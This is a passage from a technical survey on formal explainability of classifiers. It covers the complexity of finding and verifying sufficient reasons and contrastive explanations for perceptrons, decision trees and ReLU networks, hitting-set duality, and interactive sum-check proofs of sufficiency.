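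For ReLU networks, the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess a set and then check whether it is sufficient with one query to an NP oracle, an imaginary solver that instantly answers any question in NP. To prove hardness, Barceló and colleagues reduce from shortest implicant core, which Christopher Umans had proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete. That problem is to decide, for a formula that is an "or" of several "and" terms, whether at most k of the conditions in one given term are enough to make the whole formula true, whatever the other variables are.

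A direct translation into a network fails. For the formula "(a and b) or c", the term "a and b", and k = 1, the correct answer is no, since neither a nor b is enough alone. But if the input to explain has a, b and c all on, {c} is a sufficient reason with one feature. Setting c to 0 avoids the problem here, but in larger formulas there can be short reasons that use either value of a variable outside the term.

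To keep a small reason from relying on outside variables, Barceló and colleagues make k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copies of the outside variables, and require every copy of the formula to be true. The example becomes "((a and b) or c1) and ((a and b) or c2)". Now {c1} is not sufficient, because a and c2 could both be off. A reason with at most k features must leave at least one copy's outside variables entirely open. In that copy, the only fixed variables come from the given term, so these alone must make the formula true. The proof then builds a ReLU network for the new formula from the same logical units as in the proof for checking.

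These logical units fail on real-valued features. To extend the result to such features, Bassan and colleagues add units that compute a quantity for each feature, which is zero when the feature is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. They connect these units to the output so that any positive quantity gives the original class. Only completions made of zeros and ones can then change the output.

| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Find a subset-minimal reason | Is there a reason with at most k features? |
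|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | linear time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | at most one check per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The decision tree row shows that finding a sufficient set can be hard even when checking one is easy. The checker determines whether a given set is sufficient for all completions, but we still have to find such a set. A picture with 784 pixels has about 2 × 10^22 sets of ten pixels, and the checker alone gives no way to choose which to try. Trying every set is feasible when k is very small; for example, there are 306,936 pairs of pixels. If an algorithm could find the smallest reason for any ReLU network with a polynomial number of checks, the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would collapse, which most researchers don't expect.

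### Getting close to the smallest reason

A recipient might settle for a reason at most twice as large as the smallest. Bassan and colleagues show that for ReLU networks with n features, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to get within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε > 0. They start from Umans's result that shortest implicant core is hard to approximate within n^(1−ε). The exponent halves because making k + 1 copies of the outside variables can turn a formula with n variables into a network with up to about n² features, so a factor close to n for the formula is only about the square root of the number of features in the network.

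Blanc and colleagues avoid this loss and prove hardness for n^(1−ε). Their result is about logical circuits, but it also applies to ReLU networks, which can simulate any circuit on the same binary features. Their reduction also has variables that a short reason must not use, and they replace each one with a calculation on new features, such as whether an odd number of features in a block are on. As long as one feature in the block is open, the result can still be 0 or 1, so a reason has to fix the entire block to control a single variable. Simple blocks would need about n² new features, just like the copies. Blanc and colleagues instead use a disperser, which needs only a constant multiple of n.

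A factor of n^(1−ε) is almost as bad as possible, because the full input is always within a factor of n of the smallest reason. For a million features and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 250,000, so it is hard to distinguish an input with a three-feature reason from one whose reasons all have more than about 750,000 features. Like the other worst-case results, the theorem does not establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network, but it rules out a general method with a useful guarantee for each input, even if every call to a checker were instant.

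### What an NP oracle can find

Blanc and colleagues give a randomised algorithm with a weaker guarantee. Each input has a smallest sufficient reason, and C is the size of the largest of these over all inputs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with an NP oracle and, with high probability, finds a sufficient reason with at most a constant times C^5 features. For the addressing function, C is 11, although deletion can end with a sufficient reason of 1,024 features.

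The algorithm repeatedly picks the most influential feature and sets it to 0 or 1 at random, stopping when the oracle confirms that the output can no longer change. With high probability, this takes at most a constant times C^4 features. These features form a sufficient reason for some input, but probably not for the one being explained. The algorithm therefore keeps them, resets them to their values in the actual input, and repeats the process on the remaining features until the collected set is sufficient.

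The search takes at most 2C rounds. A reason for output 0 and a reason for output 1 must disagree on some feature, because otherwise one input could satisfy both. So when a round fixes all the features of a reason for one output, every reason for the other output has at least one fewer feature left to fix.

Choosing the most influential feature by ordinary sampling can fail. In the earlier 50-feature network that outputs 0 on a single input, flipping any given feature of a random input changes the output with probability 2^−49, too rarely for any feasible sample to detect. Blanc and colleagues instead use the oracle to draw inputs with output 0 half the time and inputs with output 1 the other half. The same flip then changes the output about half the time. In the addressing function, flipping an address feature changes the output half the time, while flipping a given data feature does so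 once in 1,024 times. The algorithm therefore starts with the address and ends with about a dozen features.

The bound is loose. If C is 10, C^5 is 100,000, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a constant times C can be achieved. C also depends on the worst input, which may need many more features than the input being explained. In the 50-feature network, the exceptional input needs all 50 features, so C is 50. Every other input needs only one feature, which can be any feature on which it differs from the exceptional input.

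Without an oracle, no efficient algorithm can achieve even this weaker guarantee unless P = NP. Blanc and colleagues prove this by replacing each variable of a formula with a block of features, as in their hardness result. If the formula is never true, the output is constant and the empty set is sufficient. If it is sometimes true and sometimes false, every sufficient reason must fix at least one whole block. An efficient algorithm with this guarantee would return a small set in the first case and a large set in the second, and so decide satisfiability.

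These results assume that the oracle is always right. Blanc and colleagues suggest extending their algorithm to an oracle that is powerful but untrusted, as in interactive proofs, where a verifier questions a prover who may lie. With deletion, an untrusted oracle that had to supply a witness for each "not sufficient" answer could not give that answer wrongly, but it could still wrongly answer "sufficient".

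## Contrastive explanations, which one run of the model can confirm

A supplier who answers "not sufficient" can prove it with a witness, so explanations built from such answers are easier to check than sufficient reasons. One such explanation is a contrastive explanation, which names features that can change the output when they alone are changed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally. The definition follows Tim Miller, who surveyed research on how people explain things and observed that someone who asks why an event happened usually means why it happened instead of some other event. A rejected applicant, for example, usually wants to know why the answer wasn't yes.

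### Feature sets and changed inputs

A set of features is a weak contrastive explanation if changing only features in the set can change the model's output. A changed input that gets a different output is called a witness. The set is a contrastive explanation if no proper subset of it is also a weak contrastive explanation.

In the running example, the input (1,1,1) gets output 1. Turning off feature 1 gives (0,1,1), with output 0, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Turning off feature 2 or feature 3 alone leaves the output at 1, but turning off both gives (1,0,0), with output 0, so {2,3} is the other contrastive explanation. The sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are only weak contrastive explanations, since turning off feature 1 alone is enough to change the output.

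A set is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason. The witness for {2,3} is the same input that refuted the sufficiency of {1} earlier. (The two types of minimal explanation also determine each other completely, through a relation called hitting-set duality.)

A counterfactual is the changed input, while a contrastive explanation names only the features that change. One contrastive explanation can have many counterfactuals. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, use a model that grades students. The score is the higher of the research project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), the exam (60%) and the homework (10%). A score of at least 7 earns a B and at least 9 an A. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project scores 8 and gets a B. The quiz alone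 is a contrastive explanation, because a quiz mark of 9 would raise the average to 9.2 and earn an A. Any quiz mark from 8.4 to 10 would also earn an A, and each of these marks gives a separate counterfactual.

With binary features, a contrastive explanation has only one witness, the original input with every feature in the explanation flipped. If a witness left one of those features unchanged, the explanation would still work without that feature and so would not be minimal. The recipient can therefore build the witness from the explanation. When features have more than two values, the supplier has to send the witness too.

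### What the recipient can check

To check the claim that {2,3} can change the decision, the recipient confirms that (1,0,0) differs from the original input only in those two features and runs the model on it once. This works for a network of any size, and the recipient doesn't need to see the weights. One run usually can't confirm a claim of sufficiency, because that claim covers every completion.

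Finding the witness can be hard. A given set has a witness exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient, so deciding whether it has one is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

In practice, an adversarial attack can search for a contrastive explanation. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out that whenever an attack finds a nearby input with a different output, the features it changed form a weak contrastive explanation. But an attack on a picture may change every pixel slightly, and the set of all pixels explains very little.

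Deletion can shrink such a set. It returns one feature to its original value, searches for a witness that changes only the remaining features, and drops the feature if the search finds a witness. If the search misses a witness, the feature stays in the set unnecessarily, but the set is still a weak contrastive explanation with a valid witness. To guarantee a subset-minimal result, the search tool must be complete, so that it always finds a witness if one exists. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) lists completeness among the properties a tool needs to compute formal explanations.

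One run can't confirm that a contrastive explanation is subset-minimal, because the claim covers every input that changes only some of the features in the set. If the features are binary and the set is small, the recipient can easily try all these inputs. A set of m features takes 2^m − 2 runs, which is two for {2,3} and 1,022 for a set of ten. Short contrastive explanations are therefore the easiest to check, unlike short sufficient reasons. With real-valued features there are infinitely many inputs to try, so the recipient needs a solver.

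### The smallest change

Barceló and colleagues use the name MinimumChangeRequired for the question of whether changing at most k features can change the output. For perceptrons, it is enough to try flipping the k features that move the total furthest towards the other output. In the running example, flipping feature 1 lowers the total from 1 to −1, so the answer is yes for k = 1.

For decision trees and free binary decision diagrams, an algorithm can work upwards from the end points, recording at each test the fewest changes that lead to the other output. The diagram for the running example tests feature 1, then 2, then 3. From the test of feature 3, reaching output 0 takes one change. From the test of feature 2, it takes two, because feature 2 must also be switched off. At the top, switching off feature 1 takes one change and keeping it on takes two, so the minimum is one. The algorithm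 needs only a single pass, whereas finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-complete.

For ReLU networks, MinimumChangeRequired is NP-complete. It is in NP because the recipient can count the changes in a witness and run the network on it. To prove hardness, Barceló and colleagues reduce from vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether k points are enough to touch every line in a graph. Each point becomes a feature, and each line becomes the condition that at least one of its ends is on. The network outputs 1 if all the conditions hold. If the graph has at least one line, the output is 0 when every feature is off. Turning on a group of features then changes the output exactly when the corresponding points touch every line, so the smallest change has the same size as the smallest cover.

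Suppose the graph has three points, a, b and c, with lines from a to b and from b to c. The network computes "(a or b) and (b or c)". Turning on b is enough, so {b} is the smallest contrastive explanation. The set {a,c} is also subset-minimal, but it has two features.

Vertex cover is easy when k is small, even in large graphs, because solving it takes time proportional to at most 2^k times the size of the graph. The reduction therefore leaves open whether small changes are easy to find in large networks. Barceló and colleagues study this with parameterized complexity, which separates the effect of k from that of the network's size. For networks whose weights have few digits, they use a hierarchy of classes related to circuits of increasing depth. If the levels of this hierarchy are all distinct, which nobody has proved, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for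 networks with 6.

A witness shows that a change of a certain size alters the model's decision, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For a picture with 784 black-and-white pixels, a recipient could confirm that a three-pixel change is the smallest by trying every change of one or two pixels, which takes 307,720 runs. For a ten-pixel change, the same check would take more than 10^20 runs.

### Unrealistic witnesses

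A witness may be an input that could never occur. Such inputs can make sufficient reasons too long, but in contrastive explanations they can produce advice that nobody can follow, and they can hide better advice.

Suppose that features 1 and 2 in the running example always have the same value. Then the witnesses (0,1,1) and (1,0,0) are impossible, but (0,0,1) is possible and gets output 0, so the useful explanation is {1,2}. Under the original definition {1,2} is not subset-minimal, because {1} is enough if impossible inputs count. Discarding explanations with impossible witnesses afterwards would therefore leave nothing, so the search has to take the constraint into account from the start.

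How much this matters depends on the purpose. An applicant needs a change that is possible in real life, but someone testing a system against attack may care about every input the system accepts, however odd.

If the constraints are known rules, the recipient only has to test the witness against each rule, but finding a witness may become much harder. For example, a decision tree might output the value of a feature z, under the rule that z can be on only when a formula F over the other features is true. Flipping z changes the output, but if z is off in the input, a realistic witness must also make F true, so the search has to find an assignment that does.

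Rules for what counts as realistic are often hard to write, so a trained context indicator may have to judge it. The recipient then runs both the model and the indicator once. *Hard to Explain* proves that explaining a model together with an indicator is at least as hard as producing the same type of explanation for the indicator alone. If a decision tree has a neural network as its indicator, even a search for explanations that was easy for the tree alone becomes NP-hard. If the model is itself a neural network, adding such an indicator leaves the worst case in the same complexity class, because a single network can act as both classifier and indicator.

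The indicator could be wrong, but the recipient can look at the witness, which is a single picture or loan application. A sufficient reason has too many completions for anyone to look at them all.

Another option is to require the witness to lie within a chosen distance of the original input, as Izza and Marques-Silva do. Their example is a model with three real-valued features that outputs 1 when x1 is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. The input (1,1,1) has output 1. Without a limit, each feature alone is a contrastive explanation, because setting x1 to 0 or 2, or raising x2 or x3 above 3, changes the output. If the changes can total at most 1, only {1} remains.

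Measuring the distance adds almost no work for the recipient, and the supplier can search with existing tools for testing robustness. But a nearby input isn't always realistic. Adding slight noise to every pixel of a photograph may produce an image no camera would record, while doubling an applicant's income is a large change but a plausible one. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore allow constraints in addition to the distance limit. If the limit is so small that no input within it gets a different output, there is no contrastive explanation.

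### Counterfactuals that cover more than one input

A contrastive explanation guarantees a different output only for its witness, the specific input that shows the change. An applicant who follows the advice may still be rejected if another feature has changed in the meantime. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines two stronger types of explanation.

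The closest-world explanation comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, of the worlds where A is true, B is true in all those most like ours. For a classifier, the explanation lists every input that gets a different output with the fewest possible changes to the original input. In the running example, this list contains only (0,1,1). For real-valued features, the list can be infinite.

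A conjunctive counterfactual explanation has three parts: the features to change, a witness that gives their new values, and a support, the set of features that must keep their original values. The output must differ from the original whatever values the remaining features take. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both on or x3 is on. The input (1,0,0) gives output 0. Turning on x2 changes the output as long as x1 stays on, whatever x3 is, so the support is {1}. Turning on x3 changes the output whatever x1 and x2 are, so the support is empty.

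They prove that the feature sets in these explanations are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the extra guarantee comes from the support. They also show how to compute the support. Given a contrastive explanation and its witness, some subset-minimal sufficient reason for the witness's output contains all the changed features, and the other features in that reason are the support. Every changed feature must be in the reason, because otherwise that feature could return to its original value while the output stayed the same as the witness's, and a smaller change would have been enough. Deletion therefore only needs to test the features that did not change.

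The recipient can still confirm the witness with one run, but the support is harder to check. It is part of a sufficient reason for the new output, so checking it means checking every completion.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, using boosted trees and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Explanations took an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. They tried listing the closest worlds only for the trees, and reached a five-minute limit in 428 cases. They also ran every witness from the network solver through the trained network, which guards against the solver's rounding errors.

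For the networks, the explanations changed 2.1 features on average, while the support contained 20.6. DiCE, a heuristic tool that returns a single changed input, also changed 2.1 on average. On one dataset with 58 features, DiCE changed 4.2 and the formal method changed 6.1. The formal method can change more features because a subset-minimal set need not be the smallest.

The guarantee often covers little beyond the witness. On average, 58.3% of the features were free for the trees but only 17.4% for the networks, and 21.8% of the network explanations had no free features. This is partly because the solver often returned a witness that barely crossed the decision boundary. Choosing new values further from the boundary for the same features raised the average share of free features to 22.2% and reduced the share of explanations with no free features to 11.8%.

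## How sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other

Given all the contrastive explanations of a decision, one can compute all its subset-minimal sufficient reasons without running the model again, and vice versa. Both computations use minimal hitting sets. A hitting set of a list of sets shares at least one element with each set on the list, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of them.

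Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

### The proof

A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation C, then the witness for C changes only features outside S and still gets a different output, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some completion of S gets a different output. The features that differ between this completion and the original input all lie outside S and form a weak contrastive explanation. That explanation contains a subset-minimal one, which also shares no feature with S. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

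Changing a set of features C can alter the output exactly when C shares a feature with every subset-minimal sufficient reason. If C misses a sufficient reason, changing only C leaves that reason intact, so the output stays the same. Conversely, if changing C can't alter the output, the features outside C are sufficient, so they contain a subset-minimal sufficient reason that C misses.

The argument works for any model with finitely many features, whatever values they take. If the output is constant, there are no contrastive explanations to hit, so the empty set is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason.

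In the running example, the contrastive explanations for (1,1,1) are {1} and {2,3}. A hitting set must contain feature 1 and at least one of the other two, so the minimal ones are {1,2} and {1,3}, which are the two subset-minimal sufficient reasons. Conversely, a set meets both {1,2} and {1,3} if it contains feature 1 or both 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2,3} again. The complete reason, "feature 1, and also feature 2 or feature 3", has one condition for each contrastive explanation. Changing the constant from 3 to 2 swaps the two lists, so {1} and {2,3} become the sufficient reasons and {1,2} and {1,3} become the contrastive explanations.

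The result goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices. Reiter defined a conflict as a set of components that can't all be working, given how the device behaves, and showed that the possible diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. To apply this to a classifier, Ignatiev and colleagues write one statement for each feature, that it has its given value, and add the statement that the output differs from the original. Together these statements are contradictory. A minimal group of feature statements that contradicts the output statement is a sufficient reason, and a minimal group whose removal resolves the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

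The duality holds only if a contrastive explanation may lead to any other output. With more than two classes, people often ask why they didn't get one particular class. In the grading model from the previous section, the student with a B could ask why the grade wasn't lower. Lowering it requires changing the project mark and either the exam or the quiz mark. The project mark alone hits both of these sets, so fixing it at 8 rules out a lower grade. But it doesn't guarantee a B, because a better quiz mark would earn an A. Contrastive explanations aimed at one class are dual to sets of features that rule out that class when fixed, which is weaker than fixing the output.

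### What a recipient can do with counterexamples

A recipient can refute a supplied set by finding one contrastive explanation that shares no feature with it. In the running example, {2,3} shares no feature with {1}, and the witness (0,1,1) refutes every set without feature 1. A recipient who has confirmed some witnesses for a decision can therefore test any further set against them by comparing lists of features, without running the model again.

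Passing this test doesn't prove that a set is sufficient unless the list of contrastive explanations is complete, and running the witnesses can't show that it is.

An incomplete list of contrastive explanations can still prove a lower bound on the size of a sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason must hit every set on the list, so it is at least as large as the list's smallest hitting set. In the running example, {1} and {2,3} have no feature in common, so any sufficient reason needs at least two features. The recipient can check this by running the model on (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), and doesn't have to trust whoever made the list, because a false witness would fail this check. The sets on the list don't have to be subset-minimal, since a sufficient reason must also hit weak contrastive explanations.

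These bounds can be strong. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) shows how to build a decision tree whose subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of any given list of sets. The input being explained has every feature on, and for each set on the list, the tree outputs 0 on the one input with exactly that set switched off. If the list splits 40 features into 20 disjoint pairs, the tree has 20 contrastive explanations and 2^20 = 1,048,576 subset-minimal sufficient reasons. Twenty runs of the tree, each with one pair switched off, prove that every sufficient reason has at least 20 features.

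The bound is harder to read off when the sets on the list overlap. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses a model with four features that outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are on and ignores the fourth. With every feature on, the contrastive explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Any two of these sets share a feature, but no feature is in all three, so the bound is two. For long lists, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but the recipient can do it with a solver and without the network.

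The recipient still needs a full check to show that the supplied set is sufficient, because a lower bound doesn't show this. But once a check has confirmed that a set of 20 features is sufficient, a list with a lower bound of 20 proves that no sufficient set is smaller, which the tests for subset-minimality can't prove.

### Searching for the smallest reason

The same idea gives an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient reason. It keeps a list of counterexamples, which starts empty, and repeats these steps:

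1. Find a smallest set H that hits everything on the list.
2. Check whether H is sufficient. If it is, stop and return H.
3. If it isn't, take the witness from the checker, shrink the set of changed features until it is subset-minimal, and add it to the list.

The returned set is a smallest sufficient reason because every sufficient reason hits the whole list, and no set smaller than H does. The search always ends because H hits everything on the list, so each counterexample it misses must be new.

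On the running example it could go like this:

| Round | Counterexamples so far | H | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | empty set | not sufficient, (1,0,0) gives 0, add {2,3} |
| 2 | {2,3} | {2} | not sufficient, (0,1,1) gives 0, add {1} |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1} | {1,2} | sufficient |

Shrinking the counterexamples can reduce the number of rounds. If the checker returned (0,0,0) in the first round and the algorithm added {1,2,3} without shrinking it, H could next be {1}, then {2}, then {3}, then {2,3}, and the search could take six rounds.

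Every round except the last ends with a counterexample, which an adversarial attack can often find, so the algorithm needs a complete checker only when the attack fails. If the attack finds every counterexample, the algorithm needs just one proof of sufficiency, whereas deletion needs one for each feature it drops, or 764 to get from 784 pixels to 20. But deletion can treat a timeout as "not sufficient" and carry on, while a timeout here leaves the search without a counterexample to add. The size of the last H is then still a lower bound on the size of the smallest reason, and a sufficient set from deletion gives an upper bound.

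The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a model has 21 features and outputs 1 when at least 11 are on. For an input with all 21 on, any 11 features are both a smallest sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation. The search can return a set of 11 only after the contrastive explanations on its list rule out every set of ten. Each set of ten overlaps every contrastive explanation except the one made of the other 11 features, so the list must contain all 352,716 contrastive explanations. With 41 features and a threshold of 21, it must contain about 269 billion.

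This model is a perceptron, and deletion finds a smallest reason for it in 21 checks, whatever order it tests the features in. The search is slow here because it uses only counterexamples to prove that no smaller reason exists, and for this model any such proof is enormous. A proof that counts to 11 would be much shorter, but it requires looking inside the model.

### Listing every explanation

The search can continue after it finds a sufficient reason. Each later candidate must still hit every counterexample and must also leave out at least one feature of every sufficient reason found so far. If a candidate is sufficient, deletion shrinks it to a new subset-minimal reason. When no candidate remains, both lists are complete. In the running example, the search finds {1,3} after {1,2}. Any further candidate would have to contain feature 1, so it would have to leave out both 2 and 3 and would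 miss {2,3}.

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list every sufficient reason and contrastive explanation for boosted tree models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. On the adult dataset, an input had 9.4 sufficient reasons and 11.9 contrastive explanations on average, and listing them took 88 solver calls and 1.4 seconds. On german, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, and listing them took 748 calls and 16.9 seconds, though one input needed 7,829 calls. These averages are far below the exponential worst case, but the models had few features.

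*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to neural network controllers that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. One test was GridWorld, in which an agent moves across a grid towards a target. At each step, the network receives eight inputs, such as the agent's position and sensor readings for obstacles, and chooses one of four moves. The explanation fixes some inputs at some steps so that the network must choose the same moves throughout the run.

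They compared four ways of finding a small explanation on 931 runs of up to 14 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step.

| Method | Average time | Average size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the whole run as one large network | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Explain each step separately and combine | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| List the explanations step by step | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| List the counterexamples, then find a smallest hitting set | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

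Explaining each step separately is fast, but it doesn't account for how one step constrains the next, so it doesn't guarantee a smallest explanation. The other three methods are meant to guarantee one. The hitting-set method searches for counterexamples at a single step, then works backwards to check whether the run could have reached them, so most of its queries involve only a short stretch of the run.

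The averages for time and size cover only the runs that each method solved, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Treating the run as one large network should also give smallest explanations, but oddly, some of its answers had 32 features, while the hitting-set method solved nearly every run and never returned more than 16. Bassan and colleagues' conclusion about speed doesn't depend on this, since the gap in solved runs is so large.

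GridWorld is a small problem. Even a run of 14 steps has only 112 input features in total.

### Whether one feature matters

A bank's customer might want to know whether a single feature, such as their age, played any part in a decision. Huang and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and necessary if it occurs in all of them.

A feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. If a feature f belongs to a minimal hitting set, one of the sets it hits must contain f and no other member of the hitting set, because otherwise f could be removed. So each feature in a subset-minimal sufficient reason occurs in a contrastive explanation, and the same argument works with the roles reversed. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example with five features,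 where the sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {3} and the contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. Features 4 and 5 appear in none of these sets, so they are irrelevant to that decision.

Huang and colleagues show that a feature f is relevant if some set X is sufficient and X without f is not. X doesn't have to be subset-minimal. Every subset-minimal reason inside X contains f, since a reason without f would make the rest of X sufficient. A witness is enough to show that X without f is not sufficient, but showing that X is sufficient requires a full check.

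A contrastive explanation C containing f gives the same proof in another form. Here X consists of f and all the features outside C, so only the other members of C are open. If C is small, brute force is enough to check them. In the running example, C = {2,3} proves that feature 2 is relevant. The run on (1,0,0) gives 0, so changing both features alters the output. The run on (1,1,0) gives 1, so changing feature 3 alone does not. For binary features and a contrastive explanation with ten features, the proof takes 512 runs, however large the network is. A short sufficient reason containing f would leave nearly every feature open and be much harder to check.

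Deciding whether such a proof exists is harder, and how hard depends on the model:

| Model with binary features | Is this set sufficient? | Is this feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | linear time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram | linear time | NP-complete |
| Monotone classifier | two runs of the model | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

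Relevant features are easy to find in a decision tree because its contrastive explanations fit on a short list. Each path to the opposite output gives the set of features whose input values contradict that path. After removing every set that contains another one, the remaining sets are the contrastive explanations, and the features in them are the relevant ones. This method can become impractical for a diagram whose branches merge, because it can have exponentially many paths.

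For monotone classifiers, Huang and colleagues reduce satisfiability to feature relevance. Given a formula, they build a classifier with two features for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", plus an extra feature f. The output is 1 if both features of some variable are on, or if f is on and the features that are on make the formula true. The input has every feature on. Fixing both features of one variable is sufficient without f, so a subset-minimal reason that contains f can fix at most one feature per variable. Those features must make the formula true by themselves, so they give a satisfying assignment. So f is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

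Huang and colleagues place relevance for neural networks in Σ₂ᵖ, since one can guess X and then check it. They also cite a proof that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for formulas that are an "or" of "and" terms. ReLU networks can compute these formulas exactly on binary inputs, so the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for them. A bank that wants to prove that age was irrelevant has the harder task, because it has to rule out every possible X.

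Necessity is much easier to decide. A feature is necessary exactly when it is a contrastive explanation on its own, so the earlier test of flipping one binary feature settles the question. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that this works for any model one can run, including neural networks, as long as the feature has few possible values. They also show that a numerical feature needs one run for each interval between thresholds if the model only compares features with thresholds, as decision trees do. A ReLU network isn't limited to such comparisons, so checking a real-valued feature can require a solver.

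This is unusual among problems of this type. In general logic-based abduction, explanations are sets of hypotheses that account for an observation. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed that deciding whether every such explanation contains a given hypothesis is complete for Π₂ᵖ, which is Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" exchanged. In abduction, adding a hypothesis can contradict the background theory and invalidate an explanation. For classifiers, adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so deciding whether every sufficient explanation contains a given feature takes a single test of whether all the other features are sufficient without it.

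This simple test can reveal what a model has learned. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from ones produced by a generative network, with 80% accuracy on test images. In one image of a real 6, they found many pixels near the edge that could each change the output on their own, so every sufficient reason for that decision contained all of them. The generated digits often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign of a generated digit.

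## Proofs that a feature set is sufficient

One run of the model can confirm a contrastive explanation, but whoever supplies a sufficient reason must justify a claim about every possible setting of the remaining features. Checking that claim is coNP-complete for a ReLU network, so a recipient with little computing power needs more than the feature set itself to verify it.

No type of short certificate can work for every network unless NP = coNP. If every true claim of sufficiency had a polynomial-length certificate checkable in polynomial time, the problem of checking sufficiency would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to it, so all of coNP would be in NP too. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, make the same point about proofs that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Most researchers expect that NP ≠ coNP,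 but this is unproven.

The recipient can still get help, either by questioning the supplier and accepting a small chance of being fooled, or by accepting ordinary proofs that are sometimes very long.

### Asking random questions

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover whose computing power is unlimited, then accepts or rejects a claim. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. According to *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017), the verifier must always accept a true claim from an honest prover (completeness) and must reject a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does (soundness). Both properties are proved for every claim and every possible prover, rather than estimated from test data.

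The chance of error is easy to reduce by repeating the check. If a false claim passes one run at most one time in three, it passes all of 20 independent runs less than once in three billion.

Sipser and Fortnow (1988) asked whether coNP claims have such proofs in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, when the question was still open. At the end of 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found that they do. Adi Shamir then extended the result to every question an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory. So for any ReLU network with binary features, a powerful enough prover can convince a weak verifier that a set of features is sufficient.

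### Catching a false claim with the sum-check protocol

These results use the sum-check protocol, which verifies a claimed total over all settings of some binary variables. For sufficiency, the total is the number of counterexamples, meaning completions that get a different output.

Suppose a prover falsely claims that {1} is sufficient for input (1,1,1) in the running example. With feature 1 on, the model returns 0 when features 2 and 3 are both off. The polynomial (1 − x2)(1 − x3) is 1 for that completion and 0 for the other three, so its sum over the four completions is 1. The prover has to claim that the sum is 0, because it would be 0 for a sufficient set.

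Writing the condition as a polynomial lets the verifier plug in numbers other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The numbers 0 to 100 with this arithmetic form a finite field.

1. The prover must send the total as a function of x2 alone, with x3 already summed out. The correct function is 1 − X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The verifier checks that the two values add up to the claimed total of 0, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 1 − 2X.
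2. The verifier draws a random number for x2, say 5. The prover's line gives −9, while the correct line gives −4. The prover now has to defend the claim that the total over x3, with x2 set to 5, is −9.
3. The prover must send this as a function of x3. The correct function is −4 + 4X, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to −4. The prover sends −9 + 9X instead, which passes the check.
4. The verifier draws a random number for x3, say 7. The prover's line gives 54. The verifier puts 5 and 7 into the original polynomial and gets (−4)(−6) = 24. The numbers differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

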